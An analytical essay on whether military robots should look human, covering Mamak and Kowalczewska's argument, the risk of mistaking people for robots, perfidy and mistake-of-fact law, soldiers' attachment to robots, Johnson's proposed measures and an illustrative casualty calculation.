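Scholars were arguing about the shape of military robots before any army had a humanoid to test. Mamak and Kowalczewska wrote in *Military robots should not look like a humans* (2023) that no humanlike robot had yet reached a battlefield and that armies should continue to keep them off it. Foundation sent its two Phantom humanoids to Ukraine two and a half years later.

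Mamak works on criminal law and the ethics of robots, and Kowalczewska on the law of armed conflict. Their argument has five steps:

1. Armies justify robots mainly by saying that they reduce human deaths and injuries.
2. If some robots look human, soldiers who fire from a distance or in a hurry will sometimes take a person for a robot.
3. Soldiers will also become attached to humanlike robots. They will hesitate to sacrifice one to save a person, or risk a life to save one.
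4. Both reactions will kill people who would have lived if the robots had looked different.
5. An army that uses robots to spare lives should therefore not make them look human.

The conclusion is conditional, since Mamak and Kowalczewska do not endorse military robots of any shape. They define "looking human" broadly, to include both a future android that could pass for a person at first glance and any machine of human height that walks on two legs and has hands. Phantom fits the second description. It has a visor instead of a face, but a soldier could not see that from 300 metres away.

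Mike LeBlanc of Foundation starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He told Campbell there is a "moral imperative" to send robots like Phantom to war instead of soldiers. Both views could be right, because LeBlanc compares a humanoid with a human soldier, while Mamak and Kowalczewska compare it with a robot of another shape.

Much therefore depends on how many dangerous jobs need a human body, and writers in 2026 disagree about that. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, favours wheeled and tracked robots, partly because they are lower to the ground and may survive longer. Wu Minwen (2026), in the China Youth Daily article *人形机器人上战场：噱头还是趋势？*, argues that people can move through places that tracked and four-legged machines cannot, and expects humanoids to catch up with people. Wu adds that humanoids could fill soldiers'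 posts in armies that cannot recruit enough people. The US Army, for example, met only 75 per cent of its recruiting target in 2022.

Neither has results yet. Parakilas reports that in September 2026 Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, set the goal of a first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months.

### Mistaking people for robots

Today, a soldier who sees an upright figure in the distance knows it is a person and has to work out whether that person is a fighter. Once one side uses humanoids, any upright figure might be a machine. Mamak and Kowalczewska give two reasons why soldiers would then fire sooner. A robot may be deadly at close range, so it is safer to destroy it from far away. Soldiers may also be more willing to destroy equipment than to kill a human being. Firing sooner would leave them less time to notice that the figure is a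 civilian.

An observer could make several different mistakes, and some are worse than others.

| What is there | What the observer takes it for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian | An enemy robot | A soldier kills someone the law protects |
| A wounded or surrendering enemy | A damaged robot | A soldier kills someone the law protects |
| An enemy who is still fighting | An enemy robot | A lawful killing, perhaps with less reluctance |
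| An enemy robot | A person | A soldier hesitates, or waits for it to surrender |
| An armed robot | A harmless civilian robot | A bystander walks up to it |

According to Humanoid.guide, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that as humanoids become familiar in civilian life, people may misread the danger of an armed one. A child who has met a friendly humanoid in a shop might approach an armed humanoid, but that experience would give the child no reason to approach a tracked vehicle with a gun on top.

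There is little direct evidence about how often people would confuse humans and robots. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), which examines attitudes to humanlike robots, reports that videos of today's robots deceived participants in two supplementary studies. Video gives viewers fewer clues than seeing a figure in person, but drone pilots also see their targets on video.

Wu goes further and writes that Phantom gives off heat like a human's, so that an infrared camera can hardly distinguish its outline from a soldier's. Wu gives no measurement or source for this. A robot's heat comes from its motors and electronics, so at close range its hot spots would probably be in different places from a person's. From far away, both might look like an upright warm blur.

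Wu counts this resemblance as an advantage because it helps to conceal the robot. An army could therefore want the confusion that Mamak and Kowalczewska fear. If its humanoids pass for soldiers, the enemy cannot tell which figures are worth an expensive missile. Enemy soldiers would make the mistakes, and the civilians who die may live in a third country.

Human-shaped objects already deceive people in war. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins placed in trenches. Armies also used such decoys in the Second World War. A drone that hits a mannequin wastes its explosives and kills nobody. But a pilot who has struck several mannequins may begin to doubt that motionless figures are people. He might then ignore a wounded man, or strike him with fewer qualms. Giving up humanoid robots would not remove this source of doubt. However, a mannequin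 cannot carry a rifle towards anyone, so it gives soldiers less reason to shoot first than a humanoid robot would.

One remedy is to mark the robots. Mamak had earlier proposed that robots in civilian life should be easy to distinguish from people, but he and Kowalczewska doubt that such measures would work in war, where soldiers have so little time. A stripe that civilians and soldiers can see from 300 metres also helps the enemy aim at the robot, so an army would rather camouflage it. Mud can cover paint, and paint may not show up on an infrared camera. An army could fit radio tags that identify its robots to its own troops, but the signals could reveal the robots' positions to the enemy.

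Mamak and Kowalczewska say that a humanoid robot must carry the badges of the army that owns it. Soldiers wear the same badges, so a badge shows which side the robot is on without distinguishing it from a person. Marking robots would also protect civilians only as long as soldiers treated every unmarked figure as human, and they would have less reason to do so once one army used unmarked robots.

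A nonhuman outline would be harder to hide than a painted mark. Designers could leave off the head, widen the body or fold the arms in front like a mantis, and the robot might still climb stairs and open doors. This would address much of the worry about mistaking robots for people, but it would mean accepting Mamak and Kowalczewska's main point, since the robot would no longer look human from a distance.

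### Distinction, perfidy and the excuse of mistake

Under the law of armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires soldiers to attack only military targets. The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians and requires attackers to take precautions. Mamak and Kowalczewska classify a humanoid robot as military equipment, so an enemy may attack it at any time. Wu asks whether a captured humanoid that resembled a human in everything but biology would be a prisoner of war or equipment. Mamak and Kowalczewska would classify it as equipment regardless of its appearance.

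A humanoid robot on a battlefield makes the principle of distinction harder for the other side to follow, though its presence alone does not violate that principle. Mamak and Kowalczewska accept that an army may in theory pass robots off as soldiers, which is a lawful ruse of war, like placing a mannequin in a trench. But they say that a robot must not resemble a civilian, a prisoner, a wounded soldier or a medical or religious worker, because that would be perfidy and a war crime.

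Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which it defines as leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. A robot dressed as a nurse that walks up to a checkpoint and opens fire fits the definition. An unarmed supply robot that looks like a man in overalls does not, because nobody uses its appearance to kill or capture anyone.

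The rules therefore prohibit certain uses of a humanlike robot more clearly than they prohibit the design. Mamak and Kowalczewska still conclude that the design is legally indefensible because the law aims to keep civilian losses low. They are inferring a ban from the law's purpose, but its rules contain no such ban. Their call for a legal review before an army develops or uses such a robot has firmer support, since Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

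Their third legal worry concerns soldiers who kill civilians and then claim to have made a mistake. They compare this to a hunter who hears grunting in a bush, sees a boar-sized shape on four legs, and shoots what turns out to be a man. If the hunter had good grounds to believe it was a boar, he may not be guilty of a crime against the man. Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, similarly excuses a mistake of fact if it means the accused lacked the state of mind that the crime requires.

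A soldier who honestly mistook a civilian for a robot deserves this defence, but a soldier who shot a civilian deliberately could lie and use it too. The more human the enemy's robots look, the more believable that lie becomes. Mamak and Kowalczewska do not claim that this would happen often.

Soldiers can already say that they took a civilian for an enemy fighter. Claiming to have mistaken a person for a robot would matter most where that excuse fails, such as when the victim had her hands up or lay wounded on the ground. A soldier may not shoot a fighter who has surrendered, but he could say that he thought she was a damaged robot. Investigators could then check his camera and ask how many humanoids the enemy had nearby. Few judges would believe him if the enemy had two on the whole front, but his claim would be much harder to disprove if it had thousands.

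Existing rules leave a small gap. The First Additional Protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt, but it does not cover doubt about whether a figure is a person at all. Armies could fill the gap by ordering soldiers to treat every doubtful figure as human. That would also make it harder for a soldier to falsely claim to have mistaken a person for a robot, since a soldier who was unsure should not have fired. But it would put soldiers facing real humanoid robots at greater risk, because they would have to let some of them come closer.

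### Attachment to robots of any shape

Mamak and Kowalczewska's second worry, which they call the "patient threat", is that soldiers will treat a robot as a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong. In this case the soldier knows the robot isn't human, but his feelings slow him down or make him put it ahead of a person.

A soldier who hesitates to leave a robot behind endangers his comrades and any civilians the robot could have saved. These are different people from those at risk of mistaken identity. Mamak and Kowalczewska suggest that deaths caused by such hesitation could turn a country's public against using robots. They also point out that some countries oblige people to rescue others in danger. In those countries, someone who let a person die to spare a robot might be committing a crime.

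Mamak and Kowalczewska's evidence includes Nijssen's imaginary dilemma, in which some people would not sacrifice a robot, and the stories of robot funerals. The funerals also weaken their case, because the soldiers mourned tracked machines, not humanlike ones. They concede this, citing Kate Darling, who ran the mallet experiment and later wrote that movement is crucial because people may interpret anything that moves as alive. They reply only that people will probably attribute more feelings and human qualities to a more humanlike robot.

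That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case against the human shape. If soldiers become attached to anything that moves and works beside them, changing the shape removes only the attachment that the human shape adds. Nobody has measured that added attachment in soldiers, and Wen's simulation tested personification rather than shape. An army worried that soldiers will hesitate to risk their robots could start with cheaper steps, such as moving robots between crews, discouraging names or giving firm orders about when to send the robot.

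Mamak and Kowalczewska accept that giving up the human shape would only limit attachment, but they think it would almost entirely solve the problem of mistaken identity. The argument about mistaken identity therefore supports their conclusion much better, even though researchers have run more experiments on attachment.

### Reading a machine's intentions

Cappuccio and colleagues argue in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* that armies should use anthropomorphism. They think people attribute goals to machines so automatically that no design could prevent it. They also think soldiers need this habit, because they have to predict what a moving robot beside them will do next and have no time to study its software.

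Drivers read each other's intentions from how their cars move. When a car edges forward at a junction, other drivers see that its driver wants to go, and they wait. They do this without believing that the car itself wants anything. If self-driving trucks in a military convoy moved as a human driver would move them, the soldiers driving behind could use this same skill to anticipate a turn or a stop. Software that removed these cues would give the soldiers less warning.

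Cappuccio and colleagues make the same case for hand signals, glances and tone of voice. Soldiers need little training to use them, and a soldier who can point at a doorway keeps his attention free for other things, which is especially important in a firefight.

However, a truck can drive like a human, and a robot can obey hand signals, without looking human. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes humanlike appearance, such as a head, torso, arms and legs, from humanlike behaviour, such as conversation and social signals. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Mamak and Kowalczewska object mainly to humanlike appearance, while Cappuccio and colleagues' argument mainly requires humanlike behaviour.

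A low tracked robot could turn its camera towards where it is about to go and slow down before entering a room. Soldiers could then tell what it was about to do, and nobody would mistake it for a civilian. Mamak and Kowalczewska could still object that such behaviour encourages attachment, but they accept that attachment does not depend on a robot's shape.

Readable behaviour can also mislead soldiers. A person who glances at a door is usually thinking about it, but a robot might turn its head towards the door while its software uses a laser scanner on its back to plan another route. Soldiers would act confidently on the glance, so it would mislead them more than no glance at all. To avoid this, designers would have to connect each signal to what the software is about to do and remove signals that are only decoration. Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that current machines cannot reliably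 make sense of complex situations, so a robot that seems to understand its surroundings may also give soldiers a false idea of its judgement.

The enemy can also read these signals. A robot that looks towards its next position warns the people hiding there. Cappuccio and colleagues recognise that designers may sometimes want a machine to conceal or misrepresent its goals, for example in a fight between a drone and a human pilot. But a drone cannot easily use the same movements to show its intentions to a friendly pilot and hide them from an enemy one. A message to the friendly pilot's display would work better, though the pilot would have to look at it.

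The evidence for the benefits is thin too. Cappuccio and colleagues describe software that Australian forces tested in connection with a large exercise called Autonomous Warrior. It used virtual human characters to give units information, although text and graphs would have been easier to build. Cappuccio and colleagues infer that the designers saw no reason to worry about the characters' human looks, but the designers' view doesn't show that the units made better decisions. On the self-driving convoy, Cappuccio and colleagues admit that there is little research and rely on designers' experience.

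They apply a stricter standard to evidence of harm. They call the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to risky behaviour "scarce, merely anecdotal" and say it cannot justify a general ban on anthropomorphic design. Even if soldiers regularly became too attached to robots, they believe monitoring and training could easily counter the effects, but they cite no trial in which training did so. Their own theory gives some reason to doubt that it would, since they hold that people respond to robots as living things even when they know better.

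Their practical proposal is more convincing. They want armies to develop a robot's design and its users' training together. Soldiers could work with a prototype, and designers could change any signal the soldiers misread. Such trials would also produce the missing evidence if researchers recorded how quickly and accurately soldiers predicted the robot's next move, with and without the humanlike signals.

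### Johnson's five measures

Johnson agrees that the evidence of harm is anecdotal and does not justify a ban, but worries more about the dangers. One danger is that soldiers who think a machine is highly capable will put less effort into a shared task. In a later article, *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (2024), Johnson compares this to drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them.

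Another danger is that soldiers who see a robot as a teammate may think it deserves more protection than the people they are fighting. Soldiers also put human comrades before enemies, as Johnson acknowledges, but it is morally worse to put a machine before a person. Hoijtink and Tröstl similarly contrast soldiers' care for their robots with the moral distance from local people that remote warfare creates. Mamak and Kowalczewska do not address this risk in their argument about attachment, which covers only comrades and civilians.

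In place of a ban, Johnson proposes five measures:

1. Design AI systems that monitor errors, biases, hostile interference and the risks of anthropomorphism, and keep humans in the loop as a safeguard.
2. Train operators to keep meaningful control and to watch for automation bias and complacency.
3. Teach combatants and support staff about the benefits and risks of seeing machines as human.
4. Regulate the interfaces between people and machines to counter dehumanisation, groupthink and the blurring of moral responsibility.
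5. Plan the make-up of units together with training exercises, so that people and machines can communicate even when their links are poor.

The 2024 article adds that armies should examine legal, ethical and safety questions before they use the technology.

Most of these measures would also be useful with a tracked robot or a targeting screen. None of them directly addresses the robot's humanlike outline, and the training does not reach enemy soldiers, so they would do little to protect a civilian whom an enemy soldier mistakes for a robot. The measures are better suited to reducing overtrust, though a human in the loop is a weak safeguard if he usually defers to the robot, as Holbrook's participants did when a robot contradicted them.

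Johnson is right that the evidence about soldiers was mostly anecdotal in 2023, though experimental evidence about other people already existed, including Nijssen's dilemma and Wen's simulation. No army was using armed humanoids, so nobody could have collected field evidence about them. The lack of such evidence is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

The best policy in the meantime depends partly on which mistake would be easier to correct. An army that bans humanoids loses some years of development if they turn out to be safe and useful. Buying 50,000 that turn out to cause deadly confusion would be harder to undo, because commanders will want to use an expensive fleet and enemies may have built their own. This favours small trials before any large purchase, and counts against a complete ban on research, since only trials can show how soldiers behave.

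### Matching the design to the job

Some writers would decide case by case, based on the robot's purpose. Mamak and Kowalczewska cite Joanna Bryson, who proposed in 2018 that designers avoid giving robots forms that provoke emotional responses the machine's nature does not justify. They find this too broad for companion robots, whose purpose may depend on such responses, but right for military robots. Bryson's proposal is hard to follow literally, because the colonel pitied the stick-insect robot in the Arizona desert even though it had no human features.

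Darling's approach focuses more on how people present a robot. According to Hoijtink and Tröstl, she acknowledges that treating robots as human can help people accept them, but she is especially concerned about military robots because soldiers might extend the motto "leave no man behind" to machines. Armies bought many of those machines because they could be left behind. It is better to give a robot that walks into minefields a serial number than a name, though a medical robot that comforts wounded soldiers might need a name and a gentle voice.

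States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and participants have often warned against misusing words such as "decide", "think" and "feel" when describing machines. Mamak and Kowalczewska complain that the talks hardly touched on what the robots should look like. Careful wording in a treaty would also have little influence on a tired squad that has given its robot a human name.

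A robot's shape can mislead people about its abilities as well as its feelings. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* (2026) discusses Brooks's warning that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do". Phantom's body suggests that it can get up after a fall, which the MK1 cannot do.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoids in general, recommends making them "human compatible" rather than humanlike. Under these principles, designers copy human features where robots and humans need to coordinate and otherwise keep the differences visible, because too much likeness risks deception and misplaced trust. For example, a military robot could have no face but still have hands that fit a door handle.

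However, this advice is easier to apply to attachment than to mistaken identity. A face matters mostly at close range, and designers can leave it off without losing much. But a robot needs humanlike height and limbs to use human equipment, and an enemy can see these from far away. A robot that works well in spaces built for people may therefore have to look human at the distance where confusion is most dangerous.

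### A worked example of the trade-off

The following illustrative calculation compares an army's losses when it uses a humanlike robot and when it uses a plainer one. Most of its numbers are invented.

Suppose soldiers must decide whether targets are friends or enemies, and a humanlike design makes them follow the robot more often when it contradicts them. Call this rise in reliance *d*, and let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the robot is right. There are only two answers, so every extra decision to follow the robot either corrects a mistake or creates one. The accuracy of decisions in disagreements then changes by:

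*dp* − *d*(1 − *p*) = *d*(2*p* − 1)

Holbrook's online participants deferred to the talking humanoid 2.8 percentage points more often than to the text box. With this difference as *d*, accuracy rises by 1.7 points if the robot is right in 80 per cent of disagreements and falls by 0.8 points if it is right in only 35 per cent. At 50 per cent, the extra reliance does not change accuracy.

A robot is usually right less often when it disagrees with soldiers than it is overall, because easy cases produce few disagreements. Suppose soldiers are right 72 per cent of the time on their own, as Holbrook's students were, and the robot's mistakes are independent of theirs. To be right in 80 per cent of disagreements, the robot must be right about 91 per cent of the time overall. A robot that is right 58 per cent of the time overall will be right in about 35 per cent of disagreements.

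Next comes holding back. If soldiers withhold a humanlike robot from some dangerous tasks and go themselves, then:

extra soldier casualties = tasks × added share withheld × risk per task

If soldiers go instead of robots on an extra 5 per cent of 1,000 tasks, with a 1 per cent risk of death each time, the army loses 0.5 more soldiers on average. The comparison with the effect on targeting assumes 500 disagreements over the same period and one death for every 20 wrong decisions. The table also includes mistaken identity and the tasks that only a robot with a human body can take over.

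| Effect of the humanlike design | Calculation | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| More reliance on a robot that is right in 80% of disagreements | 500 × 0.0168 ÷ 20 | 0.42 saved |
| More reliance on a robot that is right in 35% of disagreements | 500 × 0.0084 ÷ 20 | 0.21 lost |
| Holding back | 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.50 lost |
| People killed because someone took them for robots | 10,000 encounters × 0.0001 | 1.00 lost |
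| Extra tasks taken over from soldiers | 100 × 0.01 | 1.00 saved |

Judged only by how much soldiers rely on the robot and how often they withhold it from tasks, the humanlike design causes slightly more deaths than it prevents, even with the better robot. It prevents more deaths than it causes if soldiers withhold the robot from fewer than 4.2 per cent more tasks, or if more than about one wrong decision in 17 leads to a death. With the worse robot, the design causes more deaths than it prevents even if soldiers never withhold the robot.

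The calculation assumes that soldiers' extra reliance on the robot is the same whether its advice is right or wrong. Holbrook's students gave up their wrong answers more readily than their right ones, and soldiers who did the same could benefit from a somewhat less accurate robot. The calculation also counts every death equally, although a wrong decision may kill a civilian, while holding back endangers a soldier who accepted some risk. Soldiers may also spare a robot mainly when the danger to themselves seems small, so the tasks they take over might not all be equally dangerous.

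The value of *d* is also uncertain, because it includes any effect of the humanoid's voice and responses. If the talking machine's one-point lead over the humanoid was real, the humanlike body by itself reduced reliance, and *d* for the body would be about −1. The body would then reduce both the benefit of the better robot and the harm done by the worse one.

The last two rows of the table have the largest values, even though they are based on small numbers. If the chance that a soldier fatally mistakes a person for a robot rises by only one in 10,000 for each person encountered, the harm outweighs the effects of both reliance and holding back. The benefit of a humanoid also outweighs those effects if it can do just 100 dangerous tasks that no other robot can. Researchers haven't measured either figure. They could start with the first by showing soldiers drone footage of people and humanoids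 at different distances, giving them a few seconds to decide which is which, and counting how many people they mark as machines.
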